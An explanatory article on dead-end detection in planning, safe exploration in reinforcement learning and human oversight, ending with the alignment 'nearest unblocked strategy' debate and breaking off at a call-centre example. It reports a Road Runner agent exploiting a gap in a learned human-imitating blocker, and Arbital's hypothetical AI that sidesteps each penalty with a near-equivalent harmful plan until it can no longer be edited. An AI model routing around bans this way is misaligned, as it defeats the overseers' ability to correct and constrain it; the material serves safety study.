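A *trap* is a set of states that contains no goal and cannot be left. Every state in a trap is a dead end, and a program can verify this without exploring the states one by one.

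Suppose a truck carries one package between two places, A and B. Each drive uses one unit of fuel, there is no refuelling, and the goal is "package at B". Two partial descriptions together form a trap:

- **P:** fuel 0, package at A
- **Q:** fuel 0, package in truck, truck at A

Neither description allows the package to be at B, so the set contains no goal. To confirm that the truck cannot leave the set, the program checks every action:

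| Action | From P | From Q |
|---|---|---|
| Drive, either way | Impossible without fuel | Impossible without fuel |
| Load at A | Leads to Q | Impossible: package already loaded |
| Unload at A | Impossible: package not in truck | Leads to P |
| Load at B | Impossible: package at A | Impossible: package already loaded |
| Unload at B | Impossible: package not in truck | Impossible: truck at A |

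P alone is not a trap, because loading the package leads out of it. Q must include the fact "truck at A", because a truck at B with an empty tank could unload the package and reach the goal. P doesn't mention the truck's position, so it covers two states, and Q covers one. If the truck also handled ten other packages, each of which could be at A, at B or in the truck, P and Q together would cover 177,147 states. The check would still hold, because moving the other packages changes none of the facts in P or Q.

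The trap doesn't cover every dead end. If the package is at A and the truck is at B with one unit of fuel, the truck can reach the package but not bring it back. The program could add this state as a third description, because the only possible action, driving to A, leads to P.

In *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends* (2016), Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner introduced Trapper, a program that computes traps before the search starts. It lists every combination of up to *k* facts that conflicts with the goal. It then deletes any combination from which some action leads to a situation that no remaining combination covers. It repeats this until there are no more to delete, and the combinations that remain form a trap.

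The number of combinations grows exponentially with *k*, so Trapper is practical only when *k* is small. With *k* = 2, it would find nothing in the truck example, because Q needs three facts. Without Q, Trapper has to delete P as well, and then every other combination.

Lipovetzky and colleagues tested the method on 210 problems from eight areas. A simple breadth-first search solved 51 of them without traps and 70 with one-fact traps. It also solved 70 with two-fact traps, though not the same 70. Two-fact traps helped most in a floor-painting problem, where the search went from solving none of the 20 tasks to solving eight. But they took an average of 287 seconds to compute in one experiment, compared with 0.1 seconds for one-fact traps. In peg solitaire, the method found no traps of either size.

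### Improving a detector after each failure

Trapper has to select its combinations before there is evidence of which ones matter. In *Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search*, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016) started with a simple dead-end detector and improved it whenever the search found a dead end the detector had missed.

The detector is a *critical-path heuristic*. In its simplest form, it treats a set of required facts as achievable if each one is achievable separately, so it misses cases where achieving one fact undoes another.

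In their example, A lies between B and C, and a truck at A has two units of fuel. Package 1 must go from B to C, and package 2 from C to B. This takes five drives, so the task is impossible, but the simple detector does not notice. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. The truck drives to B and loads package 1, which leaves one unit of fuel. If it drives back to A, it has no fuel left, and the detector recognises a dead end.
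2. The search has now tried everything the truck can do from B, yet the detector still accepts the state with the loaded truck at B. To continue to C, the truck would have to be at A with one unit of fuel. The detector sees that the truck can reach A and that it has one unit now, but not that driving to A uses that unit.
3. The program tells the detector to treat {truck at A, one unit of fuel} as a single requirement. Meeting it from B takes two units, so the detector now rejects the state.
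4. The detector also rejects the state in which the truck drove to C first, because bringing package 2 to B depends on the same pair. The search can skip that branch.

The detector solves an easier version of the real problem, so it never rejects a state that has a solution. With enough combinations of facts it would recognise every dead end, but each new combination makes it slower. The program therefore also learns clauses that it can check quickly. In the example, it learns that a state is a dead end if the truck is at B without two units of fuel and package 1 is not at C. The program runs the full detector only on states that these clauses do not exclude.

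The program marks a state as a dead end once it has expanded every state reachable from it, apart from those the detector rejects, without finding a goal. It can't wait until all of the state's successors are marked, because two dead ends may lead to each other, as when a truck loads a package and unloads it again. Neither state would then ever be marked. Steinmetz and Hoffmann used depth-first search, which finishes one region before moving to the next, because other search orders often revealed too few dead ends to learn from.

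The tests covered 650 tasks with limited resources, such as fuel. Budgets ranged from half the minimum needed to 1.4 times that minimum, so some tasks had no solution. Depth-first search solved 81 tasks without learning and 417 with it. Among the tasks that both versions solved, learning typically made the search several hundred times smaller in two of the three types of task, and 34 times smaller in the third. Merge-and-shrink is an established method that detects dead ends by simplifying the state space before the search. Its best version solved 253 of 300 delivery tasks, compared with 184 for depth-first search with learning. On tasks with planetary rovers, search with learning solved 208 and merge-and-shrink at most 147.

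On most of the other benchmarks they tried, learning often reduced the search substantially, but it took more time than it saved.

Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2017), in *Critical-Path Dead-End Detection versus NoGoods*, showed that a program can replace a critical-path dead-end detector with a single formula computed before the search. The formula identifies exactly the same dead ends, but it can be exponentially long. They could build it for 431 of 695 unsolvable tasks when the detector considered single facts, but for only 16 when it considered pairs.

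They then added parts of the formula during the search, each time the detector rejected a state. This increased the number of solved tasks from 285 to 303 with the pair-based detector, but made no difference with the single-fact detector, which was already so quick that there was little time to save.

### Learning traps during the search

In *Search and Learn*, Steinmetz and Hoffmann applied the same idea to traps. In the example with one package, suppose the search reaches a state where the truck is at A with no fuel and the package beside it. The truck can only load and unload, so the search soon runs out of new states. The program can turn these two states into a trap:

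1. It keeps one fact from each state that conflicts with the goal, which gives {package at A} and {package in truck}.
2. A truck matching {package in truck} might be at B and unload there, so the program adds "truck at A".
3. The truck might still have fuel to drive to B, so the program adds "fuel 0". The result is Q.
4. A truck matching {package at A} might load the package with fuel in its tank, which leads to a state outside Q. The program adds "fuel 0" here too, and the result is P.

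The search found the truck stranded only at A, but P also covers a truck stranded at B. What P covers depends on which facts the program adds. If it had added "truck at A" before "fuel 0" in step 4, P would have covered only the state it came from.

A learned trap can also be combined with another sound detector, and it may then have exits as long as they lead only to states that the other detector rejects. If that detector already rejects every state in P, the state with the truck at B, one unit of fuel and the package at A is a trap by itself, and the program does not have to learn P again.

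Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested this on unsolvable tasks, where a program succeeds by proving that no plan exists. The table shows how many tasks each detector solved within 30 minutes, before and after they added trap learning:

| Other detector | Limited-resource tasks (of 325) | 2016 competition tasks (of 327) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 → 304 | 131 → 129 |
| State equations | 18 → 262 | 213 → 225 |
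| Pattern databases | 262 → 321 | 166 → 155 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 258 → 257 | 134 → 106 |
| Modified Aidos | 261 → 321 | 259 → 246 |

Aidos won the 2016 competition for proving planning tasks unsolvable. To add trap learning to it, Steinmetz and Hoffmann had to switch off two of its techniques that were incompatible with the learning. The original Aidos solved 558 of the 691 tasks, which included 39 from another collection. The modified version solved 544 without learning and 586 with it, the highest total in the experiment.

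Learning did the most harm where one failure was little help in recognising others. In peg solitaire, the learned traps covered only states the search had already explored. With no other dead-end detector, the search solved all 24 tasks in one set, but only 18 when it also had to learn and check traps. In a bartending problem, the number of tasks solved fell from 12 to zero, and Steinmetz and Hoffmann report that generalising the failures often used up the available time.

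### Avoid conditions

People can also tell a planner what to avoid by writing an avoid condition, a formula that must stay false throughout the plan. Steinmetz and colleagues compared ways of using these conditions. The simplest is to prune every state in which the formula is true, but this can leave states from which the planner can no longer avoid making it true, such as (1,1) on the grid with the pit.

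They extended the definition of a trap to predict such states. The set may now have exits, as long as the formula is true just before or just after each exit. It may also contain goal states, if the formula is true in them. The single state (1,1) is a trap under this definition.

These traps are harder to check than ordinary ones, which only require the program to compare short lists of facts. With an arbitrary formula, the program must decide whether one formula always implies another. This problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Steinmetz and colleagues rewrite the avoid condition as a list of forbidden combinations and use simpler tests. These tests never accept a false trap, but they can miss real ones, and the rewritten condition may be exponentially longer than the original.

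Another method groups states into blocks. If every route from a block to the goal passes through a block where the avoid condition is always true, the planner can prune every state in the first block. Testing whether the condition is always true in a block is also coNP-hard, but it was rarely the slowest part in practice.

A third approach, *compilation*, rewrites the task so that an ordinary planner obeys the condition. For example, it can add "the formula is false" to the requirements of every action. The table compares the methods on tasks where any valid plan would do and on tasks with no valid plan:

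| Method | Solvable tasks (of 573) | Unsolvable tasks (of 290) |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation, three versions | 43 to 152 | 37 to 65 |
| Simple pruning | 271 | 83 |
| Two-fact traps | 279 | 125 |
| Two-fact traps plus learning | 279 | 139 |
| Blocks that give priority to the condition | 162 | 100 |

Compilation did badly mainly because it made the tasks much larger. Traps helped far more on unsolvable tasks, where the planner has to rule out every possibility, than on solvable ones, where it can stop at the first plan. The block method in the table took so long to prepare that it solved many fewer solvable tasks than simple pruning. In three of the areas, including one about loading trucks, the condition was unavoidable only in states where it already held, so there was nothing for the predictors to detect.

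### When a failure proves nothing

Traps and critical-path detectors exclude a state only after proving that no plan exists from it. A robot's failure often doesn't prove this. A robot arm typically uses a task planner to choose steps, such as putting one block on another, and a motion planner to find a collision-free movement for each step. Most motion planners for arms with many joints try random positions until they find a connected path. If the motion planner runs out of time, the movement may be impossible, or the planner may have needed longer. Permanently banning that step could therefore rule out a valid plan.

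Dantam, Kingston and colleagues (2016), in *Incremental Task and Motion Planning*, make such bans temporary:

1. The task planner finds a plan of the current length.
2. The motion planner tries to find a movement for each step within a time limit.
3. If it fails, the program bans that plan, and the task planner looks for another of the same length.
4. When no plans of that length remain, the program removes the bans, allows one more step and a longer time for each movement, and starts again.

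In the last step, the program also drops the requirement that the plan reach its goal at the old final step. This avoids the problem with the truck at the depot, where a clause depended on a plan length that later changed.

The method is *probabilistically complete*: if a solution exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as computing time increases. Dantam, Kingston and colleagues (2018) prove this in *An Incremental Constraint-Based Framework for Task and Motion Planning* by multiplying the chances of finding each movement. If a plan has three movements and the motion planner has a 50% chance of finding each, it finds all three 12.5% of the time. If a longer limit raises each chance to 99%, it finds all three about 97% of the time. Because the program keeps returning to the same plan with longer limits, the product approaches 1. If no solution exists, the program keeps raising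 its limits forever.

Banning one complete plan at a time is slow, because the task planner may put the same impossible step into many plans. A broader ban rules out the failed action at any step where the objects are in the same arrangement. The program still removes this ban when the limits increase. In simulations where the arm could grasp objects from only one side, the broader bans made motion planning 4.75 times faster on average.

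The broader ban preserves probabilistic completeness only if, for a given arrangement of objects, the arm can move between all the positions in which earlier steps might have left it. Dantam and colleagues show a case where this fails because an object the arm has just put down cuts the workspace in two. An action may then be impossible with the arm on one side but easy from the other, and the ban excludes it from both.

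*PoliMop* (Fassbind, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for walking and wheeled robots that deletes failed branches without scheduling a retry. The planner builds a tree of movements and tests them in a physics simulator. If the robot falls or hits something it should not, the planner penalises the state where the movement began and that state's ancestors. It deletes states at the tips of the tree once they have failed too often. A state that loses all its successors can then be deleted too, so repeated failures may remove a whole branch. The rule is based on an older method, RC-RRT, which only made the planner less likely to choose such states.

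A robot that trips on the way to one target might have walked safely to another, so these failures do not prove that a state is a dead end. The planner can still return to the same location from another part of the tree, which makes the deletion less restrictive than a ban on the location. But it has to find a new route there, and Fassbind and colleagues have no proof that it will. They point out that how their planner generates movements is another obstacle to guaranteeing completeness.

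With settings tuned for each robot, the planner solved all 830 problems in their general test, so the deletions did not prevent success there. Fassbind and colleagues did not compare the planner with and without pruning, so the results do not show how much time pruning saved or whether it would lose solutions in harder scenes.

Another of their experiments shows how easily a failed search can be mistaken for proof that a task is impossible. Robots had to cross a gap or climb to a platform, and none succeeded within 30,000 iterations. Once the planner's task list included placing planks or blocks, every run succeeded. The gaps may well have been impassable before, but running out of iterations could not prove it. Even a real dead end may not apply to every robot and controller. On a high stair, a humanoid with a hiking controller succeeded, while every other combination failed.

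## Learning what to avoid by trial, from 2015

The planners that learn dead ends start from a description of what each action does, and Fassbind and colleagues' robots fell over only in a simulator. Many learning agents have no such description. They can learn what to avoid by failing, by being told by a person, or by assuming that an untried option will behave like similar ones. Failing causes the damage that a forbidden set is supposed to prevent, advice takes human time, and the assumption may be false. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out that an agent without a model or prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

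### SafeOpt: spreading out from a safe starting point

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes SafeOpt, a program for tuning a device when bad settings do harm. One application is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a poor choice of electrodes can be painful. The program tries one setting at a time and receives a noisy score. It looks for the setting with the highest score, but must never try one whose true score is below a threshold *h*.

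SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is known to be safe, and a constant *L* that limits how fast the score can change from one setting to the next. It certifies a new setting *x*′ if some setting *x* that it has already certified satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where ℓ(*x*) is the lowest plausible score at *x*, and *d* is the distance between the two settings. The left-hand side is the worst score that *x*′ could have.

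Suppose a dial has settings from 0 to 10, the threshold is 3, and the score changes by at most 2 per step. The program does not know these true scores:

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

If measurements are exact and the program starts at setting 1, it proceeds as follows:

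1. Setting 1 scores 5, so its neighbours must score at least 3. The program certifies settings 0 and 2.
2. Setting 2 scores 6, which certifies setting 3 but not setting 4, because two steps away the score could be as low as 2.
3. Setting 3 scores 5, which certifies setting 4.
4. Setting 4 scores 4. Setting 5 could therefore score 2, and the program goes no further.

The best setting the program finds is 2, with a score of 6. Setting 10 scores 9, but the program never tries it. Settings 5 and 6 are unsafe, and testing the settings below them can't show that any setting above them is safe, so settings 7 to 10 are lost solutions. Sui and colleagues accept this and judge SafeOpt against the best setting reachable from its starting point, since no safe algorithm with the same information could do better. If an engineer already knew that setting 8 was safe, they could add it to the starting set,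 and the program would then find setting 10.

The result also depends on *L*. With *L* set to 1, the program would wrongly certify setting 5 as safe based on the score at setting 4. With *L* set to 3, it would never leave setting 1.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score at each setting and gives a range of plausible values. If the range at setting 2 is 4.5 to 7.5, the lower end is too low to certify a setting one step away. Once further measurements narrow the range to 5.2 to 6.8, the lower end is high enough to certify setting 3. SafeOpt always measures the setting with the widest range among those that might be best or might help certify others. A simpler version that chose settings only for high scores sometimes got stuck, because it didn't measure enough of the mediocre settings at the edge of the certified region.

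Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best reachable one. The proof assumes that the score is smooth, that *L* is correct and that the noise is bounded. They tested SafeOpt on existing data, including 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable settings safely, while a standard optimiser soon chose a harmful one. In a test on film ratings, the standard optimiser's fourth suggestion to one viewer was a film the viewer had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt's first four suggestions to that viewer were all above it, but it very occasionally made an unsafe suggestion to other viewers.

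*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the method to the controllers of small flying robots. In practice *L* is hard to know, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises earlier methods for adding a critical parameter like this. Sui and colleagues note that a user can drop *L* and certify a setting as safe whenever the whole plausible range the Gaussian process predicts for it is above the threshold, though the safety of the search then depends on the statistical model alone.

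### Agents that forget their failures

SafeOpt assumes that one trial does not affect the next. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent takes a sequence of actions that change its situation, and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The obvious way to teach the agent to avoid failure is to give it a large negative reward each time it fails.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, show that an agent may forget what it has learned about avoiding failure. They studied deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the future reward of each action and usually train on a store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding failure, failures disappear from the store. Further training then gradually overwrites what the network learned from them, until the agent fails again.

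The simplest example is a game called Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes past the top. The hill rises to the right, so the solution is to go right below a certain height and left above it. A DQN soon learned to stay on the hill, but with continued training it started always moving right and fell off.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a few steps:

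1. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last *k* states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that attempt as safe.
2. It trains the fear network on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. It never discards the dangerous ones, which is affordable because catastrophes are rare.
3. When it trains the DQN, it subtracts a penalty from the value of entering a state that the fear network considers dangerous.

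The DQN's training target becomes

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, the middle term is the estimated value of the best action there, *F* is the fear network's estimate and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 attempts. Simply replaying past catastrophes to the DQN more often did not help.

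The choice of *k*, the "fear radius", matters because failure is unavoidable from some states. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Some runs with a small radius went badly, and in these the fear network flagged danger only in the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to correct. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20. However, a wide radius labels some states as dangerous even though the agent could easily recover from them.

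A large enough reward can still outweigh the fear penalty. This may have happened in the Atari game Seaquest, where the agent with intrinsic fear scored more than the ordinary DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. In Asteroids, it scored more and lost fewer lives.

The penalty can also discourage good behaviour near the danger. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, a perfect fear network lowers the average reward by at most λε. If ε is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 with the λ they used for the Atari games, 0.5. With the λ they used for Adventure Seeker, 40, the limit rises to 0.4, which would be a large part of the reward.

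### Shields

Intrinsic fear can predict catastrophes only after the agent has experienced some. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, avoid this by computing a hard ban before training begins. Their *shield*, a safety filter for a learning agent, requires a formal statement of what must never happen and a rough model of how the environment can behave. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety.

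One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve, and must learn to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The safety model includes only the flow rates, which are 1 to 2 litres per second in when the valve is open and 0 to 1 litre per second out.

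The program treats this as a game against the environment. It finds every state from which the agent can stay safe however the environment behaves, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, and forbids closing it when the level is below 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before the valve can reopen.

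This is close to Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, similarly, the shield bans an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. But if the actual inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, the shield still forbids opening the valve at 94 litres, even though that would be safe.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions because the shield always replaces them, in which case the shield has to stay in place after training.

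Alshiekh and colleagues report computation times for some of their shields, all two seconds or less. In a simulated driving task, the agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, shielded agents found the best policy much sooner. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and left the score about the same. In one grid game, agents that were penalised when the shield corrected their actions settled on a longer path than necessary. The agent that found the shortest path had no such penalty. It ranked three actions, and the shield chose the first safe one.

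If the tank fills faster than the model allows, the shield's calculations no longer apply, and the shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues construct it, then allows every action. They consider some model unavoidable, since without one the agent cannot know in advance which actions are unsafe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the work of building a model by generating it automatically from a set of grid games, and lets the user adjust the shield's threshold. The rules of those games are already programmed, unlike those of a street or a hospital ward.

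### Learning to block from a human overseer

If nobody can write a safety model, a person can watch the agent and stop it. Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games in which they declared certain events to be catastrophes:

1. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched a slowed-down game, blocked each catastrophic action and substituted a safe one. The agent also received a penalty.
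2. The researchers trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe in their data, at the cost of some unnecessary blocks.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

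Agents that received only a penalty never stopped causing catastrophes, even when the penalty was larger than anything they could gain. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. After one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to 30%. It didn't completely stop attempting catastrophic actions until the researchers switched off learning and made it always choose its preferred action.

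Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was dying on the first level, but agents can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying that level than by moving on to the next one. The first Blocker worked until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait for its pursuer to kill it in the top right corner, where its position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

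This kind of error differs from a classifier's ordinary mistakes because the agent tries many behaviours and repeats those that are rewarded. If the forbidden set has a gap where reward is high, training tends to lead the agent into it.

The human time needed is the product of three numbers: the seconds a person takes per observation, the number of observations for each catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. Saunders and colleagues worked it out for Pong:

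| Agent being watched | Time per observation | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | About 4 hours |
| Agent that already avoids most catastrophes | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | About 110 days |

The safer the agent is, the longer it takes to collect examples of what it must not do. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year. They suggested making the agent look for catastrophes early, perhaps in a simulation, or calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar state.

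All three games were also chosen so that the overseer could prevent a catastrophe at the last moment. In Pong, a player can lose an ordinary point because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent failures of that kind, the overseer would have to recognise states from which failure is unavoidable. In recent robotics research, *UniIntervene++* (2026) has a learned agent decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand back control, but a human can still take over if the agent fails.

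### Dead ends in intensive-care records

Doctors cannot ethically try a treatment on patients to find out whether it kills them, but hospitals have records of patients who died. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used such records to look for treatments to avoid. They considered this more realistic than finding the best treatment from limited data.

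They define a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their rule is that if a treatment leads to a dead end or immediate death with probability at least λ, a policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead end should therefore be chosen at most 20% of the time, and one certain to do so should never be chosen.

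Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the program learns a value function *Q*, in which death counts as −1 and everything else as 0. If *Q* is exact, −*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the chance that a patient in state *s* will die after treatment *a*, even if every later treatment is the best available. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy π obeys the rule for every λ if

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

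The limits cannot always be met. If each of 25 possible treatments carries a 99% risk of death, the limits of 1% each add up to only 25%, but a doctor still has to choose one.

The data came from 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. The program summarised 44 measurements every four hours. Each of the 25 possible treatments combined one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. One network estimated the risk of death and another the chance of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues set the thresholds for a red flag at a 25% risk of death and a 75% chance of recovery.

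Among patients whose data was not used to train the networks, red flags became much more common as death approached. The program classified more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of non-survivors stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. The estimates also began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, which might give doctors some warning.

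Two days before death, the program flagged 2.7% of non-survivors as being in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The test group had 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors, so if the rates apply to the whole group, the program flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived. The five who lived cannot have been in a dead end, so a flag at that stage is far from proof that a patient is in one. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flags as exact dead ends or using them to deny anyone treatment.

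Records of what doctors did cannot show what would have happened if they had acted differently. Doctors tend to treat patients who are getting worse more aggressively, so a treatment may look dangerous because of who receives it. Fatemi and colleagues argue that survivors and non-survivors looked very similar before the first flag, which suggests that treatment made a difference. But patients with similar measurements can still differ in ways the records don't include, and the paper leaves the confounding of treatment and outcome to future work.

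The definition of death is also a problem, because a non-survivor's final record could be the point at which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors usually stop treating patients in a certain condition, almost all of them die, and the condition looks like a dead end in the data even if continued treatment would have saved some of them. Fatemi and colleagues had not tested the program at another hospital or asked clinicians to review the treatments it advised against.

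### Why no learner can avoid every trap alone

Even with better data, an agent that learns by trial may have to risk destruction to find out what to avoid. Suppose it must press one of two buttons it has never seen. In one possible world the left button destroys it, and in another the right button does. It can learn which world it is in only by pressing a button, which is too late to avoid the risk. If it presses left with probability *p*, its risk of destruction is *p* in the first world and 1 − *p* in the second, so the risk is at least 50% in one world or the other.

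*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a pair of environments in this way to show that no algorithm can do well in both. Theorists measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and what a reference policy would have earned. A good learner's average regret per step should approach zero, but an agent caught in a trap keeps accumulating regret at the same rate forever.

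Much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) explicitly assumes that an agent can behave as badly as possible, then switch to the best policy and still recover most of the value. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that a learner's prospects are bleak without such an assumption, and questions how far results that depend on it apply to the real world.

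### What a mentor makes possible

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can consult a mentor. In each round the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does that. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. A low average risk is therefore not enough, since an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

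Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking fraction of rounds.

The agent also needs a reason to apply advice about one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*: using the mentor's action from a similar situation makes the outcome worse by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. *L* is similar to SafeOpt's smoothness constant, but the agent doesn't have to know its value. The assumption would fail for an edible mushroom and a deadly one whose recorded features were almost identical, unless *L* were very large.

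Even with this assumption, an agent that asks the mentor for advice in a vanishing fraction of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never causes one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 90% of the rounds then fall in sections it has no information about, and it guesses wrong in about half of these, or 450,000 rounds. If *L* is 1, local generalization allows an average risk of one in 40,000 per wrong guess. Over 450,000 wrong guesses, this reduces the agent's chance of survival to about one in 77,000.

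The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods when mistakes are harmless. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and asks the mentor in a small, random share of rounds. After each of these answers it lowers the weights of the policies that disagreed.
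2. In other rounds it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights.
3. If that policy recommends an action that the mentor has never recommended in a similar enough situation, the agent asks. Otherwise it acts.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits how bad each one can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total regret and the rate at which it asks for help approach zero.

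They may do so very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the number of questions in *T* rounds grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), where *n* is how many numbers describe the situation. For a million rounds, this gives 100,000 questions if *n* is 1 and about 720,000 if *n* is 10. These are upper limits, so the algorithm may ask less often, but they are of little use for a robot that sees through a camera, because an image contains far more than ten numbers.

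The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, because regret is the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

The 2024 model requires the agent only to avoid catastrophe and leaves open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions change the world permanently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, even with infinitely many states and no resets. The agent's total regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of steps. It still needs a mentor and the ability to transfer knowledge between similar states.

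Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, let the agent do nothing instead of consulting a mentor. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations, and each time it either follows that policy or abstains. Within a region that it trusts, it acts unless the evidence shows that acting is harmful, whereas SafeOpt acts only where the evidence shows that acting is safe. When situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret approaches zero.

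This only helps where doing nothing is safe, as it is for a parked delivery robot but not for an aircraft in flight. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a situation, as the grid in a reachability calculation does.

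## The alignment debate on banned strategies and their near substitutes

In the experiments with a human overseer, the Road Runner agent found a gap in its forbidden set because reward was high there. In the mid-2010s, researchers in *AI alignment*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, argued more generally that closing such gaps one at a time may never be enough. The problem got its name from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others wrote about alignment. If designers exclude the option a program rates best, the program may next choose the most similar option that the exclusion does not cover, which may be just as bad.

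Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and organises files, because it knows of nothing more effective. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty, and the pattern repeats:

| The programmers penalise | The AI's next plan |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
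| Giving people any drug on a list | Invent a drug that is not on the list |
| Forcing any mind-altering drug on people | Build a separate machine to do it |
| Using any machine to do it | Pay people to do it |
| Anyone drugging people against their will | Advertise heroin so that people choose to take it |

After one more penalty, the AI returns to useful chores and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and discovers that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates. The outcome might be better if the AI kept checking new plans with people and let them change its goal, but Arbital advises against relying on that.

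Each penalty works on the options the AI has at the time, and the next failure appears only when those options expand. A test run soon after a ban can therefore find nothing wrong.

### A call-centre example

Suppose a program chooses how a telephone helpline should handle its calls. It measures success by the number of calls each operator finishes per hour, but the company actually wants to solve customers' problems:

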